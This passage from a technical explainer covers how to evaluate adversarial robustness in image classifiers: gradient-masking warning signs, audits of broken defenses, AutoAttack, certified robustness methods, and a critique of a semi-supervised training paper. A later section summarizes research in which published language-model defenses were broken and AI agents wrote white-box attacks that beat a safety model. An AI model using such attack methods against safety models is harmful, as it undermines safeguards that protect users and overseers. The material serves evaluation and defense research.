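| Error-correcting codes | Numerically unstable logarithms | Remove them, change the loss | 57 | under 5 |
| Class centers | Very large score differences | Distance to each wrong center | 24 | under 0.5 |

The developers of the resizing defense had considered an attack that covers more of the random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

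### Warning signs

Several results should make a tester suspect masking. Most of this list comes from Athalye's team, and most of the examples from Tramèr's.

- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too, so should never do worse. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images made for another network.
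- One step beats many. A multi-step attack can always include the single step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Accuracy stays high at a huge budget. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no ten-class model can beat 10%, and cited the same curve as evidence against masking.
- More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy, which means that the search hasn't finished. For an ensemble of networks trained to be diverse, the published accuracy was 48% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut it to 26%, 50 steps to 20%, 250 steps to 10% and three runs per image to 7%. A different kind of attack then brought it to 0%.
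- Random changes fool the model where gradients don't. Even 100,000 random points in S(x) should not find an adversarial example that a working gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker, although the larger set contains the smaller one.
- An attack designed for the defense barely beats one that ignores it. This usually means that the design was poor.

Random changes can also expose a simpler fault, which is that the classifier gives inconsistent answers for the same image. A few thousand random attempts per image brought one MNIST classifier below 50% accuracy. It misclassified even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

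Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results allow a rough test of the first sign, a black-box attack beating a gradient-based one. Of their 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, nine lost more than 10 points of published accuracy. Square, which uses no gradients, beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss on five of these nine and on none of the other 16. Two of the four it missed are still easy to catch, because cross-entropy Auto-PGD alone cuts their accuracy below 10%. The remaining two, a network trained with sensible adversarial learning and one of two trained with bilateral adversarial training, showed neither sign but lost 23 and 29 points. A black-box attack beating a gradient-based one is therefore strong evidence of masking, but its failure to do so is only weak evidence against it.

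### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao and colleagues designed their defense, k-Winners-Take-All, to make gradients useless. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, which makes the scores jump. Tramèr's team plotted the correct class's lead as the image changed along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even though the plot covered changes of at most 0.1%. The gradient is accurate on each flat stretch but doesn't predict the scores beyond the next jump.

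Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained version at a budget of 0.031:

| Attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28 |
| Developers' own tests | 52.4 |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 39.99 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 32.34 |
| Square | 20.44 |
| All four AutoAttack components | 18.50 |

FAB, which relies on a flat approximation of the class boundary, didn't fool the network on any extra images. Square beat the better version of Auto-PGD by 12 points, an extreme case of the first warning sign. Even the 18.5% accuracy was an overestimate, because when Croce and Hein doubled Square's queries to 10,000 and ran it ten times, accuracy on 500 images was 8.0%.

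Tramèr's team attacked another network that uses the same defense, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a published accuracy of 50.0%. At each step they estimated the slope of the loss from 20,000 random changes about as large as the budget, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps, the network's accuracy was 0.16%. The attack takes about two million evaluations per image, 400 times as many as Square makes in AutoAttack, but a white-box attacker has no query limit. Athalye's team argues that limiting an attacker's computation makes little sense, because a defense that only makes adversarial examples ten times slower to find is no more robust.

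The developers had relied partly on transfer attacks, which make adversarial images on an independently trained copy of the network. The copy can differ a lot internally from the original. Tramèr's team notes that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

### JEM-10

JEM-10 uses randomness. Its developers trained a network both to classify images and to model which images are likely. Before classifying an image, JEM-10 adjusts it in ten small, noisy steps toward more likely images. JEM-1 takes one such step and JEM-0 takes none. Croce and Hein tested all three at 8/255:

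| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Reported robust accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 92.82 | 19.8 | 6.36 |
| JEM-1 | 92.31 | 41.8 | 8.15 |
| JEM-10 | 90.99 | 47.6 | 9.92 |

The reported figures are approximate, because Croce and Hein had to estimate them from published results at other budgets.

Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each attack step for other randomized defenses, but skipped the averaging here because they found that the randomness had little effect. They attacked JEM-0 as if it were an ordinary network, with five restarts, and reused the same altered images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. Each network classified every image five times, and the table gives the averages. The ten noisy steps add 28 points of robust accuracy in the reported figures but less than 4 under AutoAttack, and an attack aimed at JEM-10 itself might reduce that gain further.

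Comparing black-box and white-box attacks would not have revealed that JEM-10 hides its weaknesses. Square, a black-box attack, left its accuracy at 79.3%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, a white-box attack, left it at 11.7%. FAB, also a white-box attack, left it at 63.1%, probably because FAB stops almost exactly at the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can push the image back to the correct side.

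### What the audits found

Athalye's team examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them masked their gradients. The team broke six of these completely and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, reducing its accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The two defenses that held up were the adversarial training of Mądry's group and a variant of it, though the variant's accuracy under attack was only about 15% at half the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

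Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defenses they selected from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often published defenses fail. Their attacks didn't always reduce accuracy to 0%. The accuracy of mixup inference, which blends the image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without blending.

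Between the audits, developers changed how they tested their own work. By Tramèr's account, almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers.

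Some failures came from ordinary programming choices. One paper's version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which can be tiny when a network is confident. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with a loss that compares scores directly. This unusually large gap led the team to look at the code.

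In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues turn such experience into a checklist. They warn that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and that following them blindly would probably do harm. They also point out that having to rebuild defenses is a practical obstacle, since Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them. Croce and Hein built a test that needs no tuning partly because they saw that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines misjudged robustness.

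### What a fixed set of attacks misses

AutoAttack treats every model as a function from images to scores and applies the same procedures to each. An adaptive attacker can inspect the defense's internals, remove a layer that only makes the gradient less useful, or identify the one component the defense depends on.

The limits of standard attacks are clearest for defenses that reject suspicious images instead of classifying them. One of the 13 adds noise to each input and rejects it if the scores change in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images on which the network is abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop close to the class boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. The detector catches both kinds of image. Tramèr's team instead picked an ordinary image of another class and searched for a small change to the attacked image that would make the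 network give both images the same scores. When the search averaged over the noise, every attacked image fooled the classifier and the detector caught none. AutoAttack's losses reward only misclassification, so they don't steer the search toward images that a detector would accept.

An attack can also overstate a defense's robustness if its loss rewards changes that don't affect the prediction. Another defense uses one adversarially trained detector per class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its developers tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising all the scores equally would also do this without changing the answer. A second attack targeted each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of normal images.

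The survey *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a subtler problem, imbalanced gradients, in which one term of the loss dominates and steers the attack's search in a poor direction. An attack that splits the loss into its terms reportedly beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

An attack designed by hand for a particular defense is sometimes weaker than a fixed one. On the ME-Net version without adversarial training, the attack by Tramèr's team reduced accuracy to 15%, compared with 18.2% for AutoAttack with averaging. On the adversarially trained version, AutoAttack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% for the team's attack. The tests may not have used identical networks, but it makes sense to run both kinds of attack.

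### Defenses since 2024

Purification with diffusion models, as in DiffPure, combines two of the older problems. The defense adds random noise to the image and then removes it over many steps, so a tester has to average over the noise and compute a gradient through all the steps. Both take a lot of computation, so testers may be tempted to use few random draws or a crude approximation, which can make the defense look more robust than it is. PixelDefend is a warning, because its developers had also considered an attack on the full system impractical.

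New training methods need the same checks. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) trains image classifiers with reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning. On CIFAR-100, with a small network and a budget of 7/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.04% after reinforcement learning and 3.48% after supervised learning. Without adversarial training, the method therefore gave no protection in this test. Combined with adversarial training, it did clearly better than supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but slightly worse on CIFAR-100 under cross-entropy Auto-PGD (17.95% against 19.02%).

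Defenses are even harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that simple programs such as PGD break image defenses more reliably than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slow, need a lot of tuning and often do worse than skilled people writing prompts by hand, so withstanding a weak one is even weaker evidence of robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, several kinds of attack, including human ones, broke 12 published language-model defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero.

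### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr's team concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has since tested this claim with AI agents that read and write code. It contains 51 working implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual l-infinity budgets. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its clean accuracy.

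The best agent in the first version of the study, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defenses. The researchers split the work into four stages, which shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Real defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a multi-step attack work | 11 |

The agents failed on the most defenses at the first stage, because of messy research code. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Masked gradients caused failures at later stages. In one case the agent wrote its own gradient for a non-differentiable step, but this gradient only returned the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for an attack. When masking made the multi-step attack fail,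 the agent never found the right fix.

In the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), published four months later, several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, but they did about equally well on the simplified ones. Published breaks of some of these defenses might have been in the models' training data, though giving agents the relevant attack paper in the first study didn't help much.

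These models are well out of date, so 37% probably understates what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) gives later evidence, but only for attacks on language models. Its agents repeatedly wrote, tested and improved white-box attack algorithms without human help, and the resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods. Against one safety model, the new attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for earlier algorithms. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defense, as Croce and Hein proposed for AutoAttack. Running an agent also costs far less than an expert's time. In the first version of AutoAdvExBench, an attempt on one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74.

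### Why adversarial training has held up better

Plain adversarial training changes only the weights of a network. The resulting classifier is differentiable and has no random steps, purifier or detector, so a standard attack can use its gradients directly. Training also counters gradient masking to some extent, because the network is trained to correctly classify any adversarial examples that a multi-step search finds. Adding pseudo-labeled or generated images to the training data adds nothing to the classifier that would obstruct gradient attacks.

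The test results are consistent with this. Athalye's team could not push the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group below the claimed figure, and noted that the network's developers had already run every check on the team's list. In the 2020 re-test, AutoAttack took only about 3 points off the claimed accuracy of that network and of the one that Carmon's group trained with unlabeled images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists two networks adversarially trained on generated images, one from Bartoldson's group and one from Wang's, among the top five on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking.

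But the protection from adversarial training depends on whether the search used in training finds images that fool the network. If the search fails, as in catastrophic overfitting, the network learns little about those images. The search also fails when developers combine adversarial training with a defense that masks gradients. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. With ME-Net, an adversarially trained network kept 32% accuracy under attack, compared with more than 40% for the same network design with adversarial training alone.

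Changing the inner search can cause masking even in an ordinary network. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation both replace the usual PGD search with their own. Their robust accuracy fell sharply in the AutoAttack re-test, and Square reduced it further than cross-entropy Auto-PGD did. Even standard PGD training can produce some masking, as the brightness thresholds in MNIST networks show. A new variant of adversarial training therefore needs the same checks as any other defense, whether it changes the loss, the search or the way it uses unlabeled images.

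## Proving robustness instead of attacking

Attacks can only show that a classifier fails. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every image in S(x), so no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof. An image without a proof may still be safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound:

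certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The two bounds can be close. Huan Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST network in 2020 with a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. Of the 10,000 test digits, 9,332 are proven to be classified correctly in every allowed version, 604 have at least one allowed version that the network gets wrong, and 64 remain undecided.

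A certificate doesn't show that the predicted label is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a certificate for the wrong label. Counting only the certificates for correct predictions requires the true labels, which are known for a test set but not when the classifier is in use.

To certify an image, a program called a verifier has to show that the correct class's score stays above every other score throughout S(x). Finding the smallest lead exactly is infeasible for large networks, so fast verifiers compute a lower bound on it. A positive bound completes the proof, but if the bound is negative, the image may or may not be safe.

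### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the verifier that needs the least computation. It starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel may take, then computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the scores. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of each input's range where the weight is positive and the high end where the weight is negative.

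Take an image with two pixel values, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a network with two hidden units, where m is the correct class's lead:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

| Quantity | Unaltered image | Range at ε = 0.05 | Range at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
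| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| m | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.6 |

At ε = 0.05, the lead is at least 0.1, so the image has a certificate. At ε = 0.1, the range for m includes negative values, so IBP gives no certificate.

But m can't reach −0.1. That would require h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0.3 at the same time, and the first happens only when x₁ = 0.4, the second only when x₁ = 0.6. IBP treats the two units as independent although both depend on the same pixel values. The true minimum is 0.1. The network withstands every change smaller than 0.15, but IBP can certify robustness only to changes smaller than 0.075. In a deep network, the error from treating units as independent builds up from layer to layer.

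### Branch and bound

Tighter verifiers bound each unit with linear functions of earlier values instead of fixed numbers, which keeps some of the dependence between units. If that isn't enough, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, usually by whether a ReLU unit (one that, like h₁ and h₂, replaces negative values with zero) is on or off. In the example at ε = 0.1, if x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and m = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ < x₂, h₂ = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. The lead is positive in both cases, so the image has a certificate after all. With enough time, this method can settle every image, but each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so testers set a time limit. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allows 600 seconds per image.

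### Training networks that a verifier can handle

Adversarially trained networks are usually too hard for verifiers. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran a leading branch-and-bound verifier on several of them, and it failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

Developers who want certificates therefore train for them. In IBP training, the loss uses the worst scores that IBP allows, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and the others at the top. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas PGD finds a lower bound. Training often starts with a small budget. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trains a network with CROWN-IBP, a variant that adds linear bounds, and raises the budget from zero to 8/255 over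 the first 100 of 200 epochs.

Oddly, the loose IBP bounds work better in training than tighter ones. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimize. But IBP training on its own also costs a lot of clean accuracy, so newer methods mix the two losses:

(1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

The mixture is no longer guaranteed to exceed the worst-case loss. This doesn't affect the certificates, because the verifier computes them after training. In an experiment by Melis and colleagues, lowering α raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell steeply.

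Lipschitz networks are designed to make robustness easy to prove. A network is 1-Lipschitz for l-infinity if changing every pixel value by at most ε never changes any class score by more than ε. The correct class's score can then fall by at most ε and any other score can rise by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε certifies that the prediction will not change. Checking this takes a single run of the network. Ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant too, but the usual estimate multiplies the constants of all the layers. As Brau and colleagues explain, the result is typically far too large to give a useful certificate.

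### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f. It defines a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the pixel values. If f gives that label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g keeps its answer under every change with an l2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The guarantee works because a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much.

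Testers have to estimate p by sampling. Carmon and colleagues used σ = 0.25, with 100 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 more to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and it applies to g rather than f.

The guarantee is also poorly suited to l-infinity. To cover every change of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the certificate needs an l2 radius of √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.435, which includes many changes that the l-infinity attacker can't make. For a certificate at that radius with σ = 0.25, f must give the right label to about 96% of the noisy copies.

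At 8/255, the required distance is 1.74, and f could be wrong on only about two noisy copies in a trillion. Confirming this would take about four trillion samples per image. With 10,000 samples, the certified distance is only about 0.80 even if the vote is unanimous, which corresponds to an l-infinity budget of 3.7/255. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it also makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 1, f would again need to be right on only 96% of noisy copies, but the standard deviation of the noise would equal the whole brightness range.

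*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) shows how much changing the norm can weaken a guarantee. Its Lipschitz network for l2 has a certified accuracy of 42.5% at a distance of 108/255, or 0.424. Covering an l-infinity budget of 2/255 requires a slightly larger l2 distance, 0.435, so the l2 certificates guarantee an accuracy of at most 42.5% at that budget. Under an l-infinity attack of that size, the network's accuracy is 68.8%.

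### Certificates with unlabeled images

Carmon and colleagues also made a certified version of robust self-training. They replaced the search for the worst change in the TRADES penalty with random noise, so the network learns to give similar predictions for an image and its noisy copies, and then applied randomized smoothing. These are their CIFAR-10 results at an l-infinity budget of 2/255, next to earlier certified methods:

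| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, labeled images only | 77.9 | 58.6 |
| Noise, plus 500,000 unlabeled images | 80.7 | 63.8 |
| IBP | 70.2 | 50.0 |
| Earlier provable defense, single network | 68.3 | 53.9 |
| Earlier provable defense, several networks | 64.1 | 63.6 |

The unlabeled images added 5.2 points of certified accuracy and almost 3 points of clean accuracy. Results varied by about half a point between training runs, so the gain is well beyond chance. Certified accuracy is measured without attacks, so the benefit of unlabeled images isn't just an artifact of weak attacks. With 8,000 labels, the method had higher certified accuracy than noise training with all 50,000 labels and no extra images. However, irrelevant images did more harm here than in adversarial training.

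Progress at this budget has since been slow. Melis and colleagues reached 65.08% in 2026, only 1.3 points more, with 79.21% clean accuracy. However, they used no extra images, and their certificates don't depend on sampling.

### The gap at 8/255

The highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 41.78%. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues reported it in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), after training SortNet, a Lipschitz network for l-infinity, with 10 million generated images. SortNet still ranks first in the comparison Melis and colleagues published in 2026, where it reaches 40.39% without generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has the best accuracy under attack on the RobustBench leaderboard, at 73.71%.

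The 32-point gap compares two different networks, so it isn't a range that contains the true robust accuracy of either. Figures for other networks help to explain it:

| Network at 8/255 | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record network, adversarial training | 93.68 | 73.71 | – |
| Seven layers, adversarial training | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| Seven layers, mixed loss with a teacher | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.52 |
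| IBP training | 48.9 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| SortNet with generated images | 54.75 | – | 41.78 |

The two seven-layer networks come from De Palma, who used the adversarially trained one as a teacher for the other. The 0.0% figure covers only the first 500 test images because branch and bound takes so long on such a network.

Adversarially trained networks have almost no certified accuracy because the proofs are loose. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about zero to 41.62%. The verifier's failure isn't evidence that the true figure is low, because the verifier can run out of time on a safe image as easily as on an unsafe one.

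The other bound, accuracy under attack, is too high when attacks miss adversarial examples. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a trained network's activation functions, seemed to raise the record network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest figure in Bunzel's sample. According to RobustBench, Auto-PGD with a smooth stand-in for the gradient then reduced it to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's accuracy. For plain adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, attacks stronger than AutoAttack have usually lowered measured accuracy by less than another half a point. Missed adversarial examples therefore probably explain only a small part of the 32-point gap, but only a certificate could rule out a larger share.

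Newer claims need the same caution. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomized defense without adversarial training, under a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients per step. This is higher than the leaderboard's best, but the test is different, and several earlier randomized defenses lost most of their accuracy under better attacks.

Training for provability also lowers accuracy. With the same seven-layer design, De Palma's certified network is 23 points less accurate than its teacher on clean images and about 5 points less accurate under attack. However, the two bounds on its robust accuracy are only 1.3 points apart, and those for the IBP network are 0.1 points apart. The low scores of these networks are therefore close to their true robust accuracy, and a better verifier could hardly raise them.

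Network size and training data explain much of the rest. The record network is far larger than the seven-layer teacher and was trained on 300 million generated images, and its accuracy under attack is 32 points higher. Certified training hasn't gained nearly as much from extra data, which raised SortNet's best certified accuracy from 39.72% to 41.78% in Altstidl and colleagues' own runs. They didn't try larger l-infinity networks because these consist mostly of fully connected layers, whose computation grows with the square of their width. Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that provable defenses couldn't yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets, and that is still true.

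On MNIST, by contrast, making a network provably robust sacrifices almost no accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, Melis and colleagues certified a robust accuracy of 93.98% for their network, while its adversarially trained teacher had 93.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound, so the certified network is provably more robust than its teacher on these test digits.

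## Comparing published robustness results

Most claims of progress in semi-supervised adversarial training rest on a difference of a few percentage points between two robust accuracies. A paper by Ghosh and colleagues, accepted to the 2026 SaTML conference on trustworthy machine learning, is useful for practicing how to read such differences because it reports tests on two datasets with both PGD and AutoAttack and gives enough detail to recompute its main claims. Ghosh and colleagues argue that robust self-training needs only a fraction of the unlabeled images, provided that this fraction includes enough images near the classifier's decision boundary.

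### How the method selects images

In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels to the extra images. Ghosh and colleagues use the same classifier to choose among them:

1. Run every unlabeled image through the classifier and record the output of its next-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarizes the image.
2. Sort these lists into clusters with k-means, which assigns each list to the nearest of k centers.
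3. Compute d₂ − d₁ for each image, where d₁ is the distance to the nearest center and d₂ the distance to the next nearest. A small difference means that the image lies about halfway between two clusters.
4. Keep the images with the smallest differences and add others at random.

The group selects images near the decision boundary because a small change is most likely to alter their predictions, which should make them the most useful for training. It adds random images to prevent overfitting to boundary cases. When the group kept a fifth of its generated CIFAR-10 images, the best mix was 40% boundary images and 60% random ones.

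All the networks train with the TRADES loss. The CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. Its perturbation budget is 0.031, and the extra images are either the 500,000 web images from Carmon's group or a million generated ones. The SVHN network is smaller, with a budget of 0.015.

### The gain under two attacks

These are the main results with real extra images:

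| Dataset | Extra images used | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 84.9 | 55.4 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random fifth | 87.1 | 57.5 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Selected fifth | 88.7 | 60.7 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | All 500,000 | 89.7 | 62.5 | 58.6 |
| SVHN | None | 94.4 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| SVHN | Random tenth | 95.3 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| SVHN | Selected tenth | 96.1 | 86.3 | 75.2 |
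| SVHN | All 531,000 | 97.1 | 86.0 | 75.3 |

Using all the extra images raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.1 points under PGD and 9.4 under AutoAttack. On SVHN, it raises accuracy by 10.4 points under PGD and 7.0 under AutoAttack. PGD therefore understates the gain on CIFAR-10 and overstates it on SVHN, although it overestimates the robustness of every network in the table.

To see why, call the difference between a network's PGD and AutoAttack figures its excess. Then

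gain under AutoAttack = gain under PGD + excess without extra images − excess with them

For CIFAR-10 this is 7.1 + 6.2 − 3.9 = 9.4, and for SVHN it is 10.4 + 7.3 − 10.7 = 7.0. A weak attack measures gains correctly only if it overestimates the robustness of both networks by the same amount.

The full SVHN network has 86.0% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 75.3% under AutoAttack. That 10.7-point gap is larger than the gain in PGD accuracy from adding 531,000 images. Comparing the labeled-only network's PGD accuracy (75.6%) with the full network's AutoAttack accuracy (75.3%) would wrongly suggest that the extra images did not help.

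### How the baseline changes the gain

The labeled-only CIFAR-10 network has 49.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. The published TRADES network, which also trained without extra images, has 53.08% on the RobustBench leaderboard, at the same budget of 0.031. The choice between these baselines changes the apparent value of the extra images:

| Without extra images | With all 500,000 | Gain under AutoAttack |
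|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, 49.2% | Ghosh and colleagues, 58.6% | 9.4 |
| Published TRADES, 53.08% | Ghosh and colleagues, 58.6% | 5.5 |
| Published TRADES, 53.08% | Carmon's published network, 59.53% | 6.45 |

The published TRADES network is also an imperfect baseline because it is somewhat larger, with 34 layers. But size probably doesn't explain all of the 3.9-point difference. When Carmon's group retrained TRADES on the 28-layer design, accuracy under PGD was only 1.3 points lower than the published network's.

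In these figures, the clean and PGD accuracies of both CIFAR-10 networks, with no extra images and with all of them, and of the full SVHN network match to the first decimal those that Carmon's group published in 2019. The AutoAttack figures, however, don't fit the published CIFAR-10 networks. Carmon's network has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so it should do at least as well at the slightly smaller budget of 0.031, but the figure given is 58.6%. The PGD figures may come from the earlier work and the AutoAttack figures from newly trained networks. If so, the two columns describe different networks, which accounts for some of the disagreement between the gains. For the published networks, the CIFAR-10 gain is 7.1 points under PGD and 6.45 under AutoAttack.

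Either way, the extra images help. The evidence that they help more under AutoAttack than under PGD on CIFAR-10 is weak.

### Whether a fifth of the data does nearly as well

Under AutoAttack, the network trained on the selected fifth of the web images has an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 58.6% for the network trained on all of them. It keeps 91% of that network's gain over the paper's own baseline under AutoAttack, but only 75% under PGD.

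The paper defines an epoch as 50,000 training images, however large the dataset is. A smaller dataset therefore doesn't make an epoch faster, and nearly all the time saved in training comes from stopping after 100 epochs instead of 200 or 400. A fair test of the selection method should also stop the full-data network at 100 epochs. Ghosh and colleagues report this comparison in an appendix:

| CIFAR-10 training | Epochs | AutoAttack, web images (%) | AutoAttack, generated images (%) |
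|---|---|---|---|
| Selected fifth | 100 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| All images, stepwise schedule, stopped early | 100 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| All images, stepwise schedule | 200 or 400 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| All images, cosine schedule | 200 or 400 | 59.8 | 59.9 |

The stepwise schedule cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 75 and 90, while the cosine schedule lowers it smoothly. With web images, early stopping and selection differ by only 0.2 points, or about 20 test images. With generated images, selection is 1.3 points better. The cosine schedule raises the full-data results, so the selected fifth is 2.0 points behind the best full-data network with web images and 2.7 points behind with generated ones. The selected fifth might also improve with a cosine schedule, but the paper doesn't report that.

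The claims hold up to different degrees:

- **Selected images beat the same number of random ones.** This is the best-supported claim. Under AutoAttack, k-means selection is ahead in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.6 points.
- **A fifth of the data does nearly as well.** This is true on CIFAR-10 if "nearly" allows for a loss of 1 to 3 points, depending on the schedule and the source of the images.
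- **Five to ten times less data gives nearly identical robustness.** A tenth is enough on SVHN, where the difference is 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, a selected tenth of the web images is 3.3 points behind.
- **Training is three to four times faster.** This holds for generated images, where training falls from 57.1 to 15.3 hours on CIFAR-10. With web images it falls from 28.5 to 14.8 hours, a factor of 1.9, and stopping the full-data training early saves just as much.

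The group also fine-tuned a diffusion model to generate boundary images directly, instead of generating a million images and discarding most of them. This cut the total time, including generation, from 61.0 hours to 15.7, compared with 19.1 for selecting from the full set. The resulting network had 57.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Several supporting experiments have only PGD results, including those with a smaller network, with few labels, and with true labels in place of pseudo-labels. These results show the same pattern under PGD in other settings, but they don't show how large the differences would be under AutoAttack.

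### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so even a perfect attack would give a slightly different robust accuracy on another set of images. If the true value is p and there are n test images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and about 95% of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. At 60% accuracy:

| Test images | Example | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
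| 10,000 | Full CIFAR-10 test set | ±1.0 |
| 5,000 | RobustBench's ImageNet command | ±1.4 |
| 2,500 | A quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set | ±1.9 |
| 1,000 | A common shortcut | ±3.0 |
| 50 | RobustBench's tutorial | ±13.6 |

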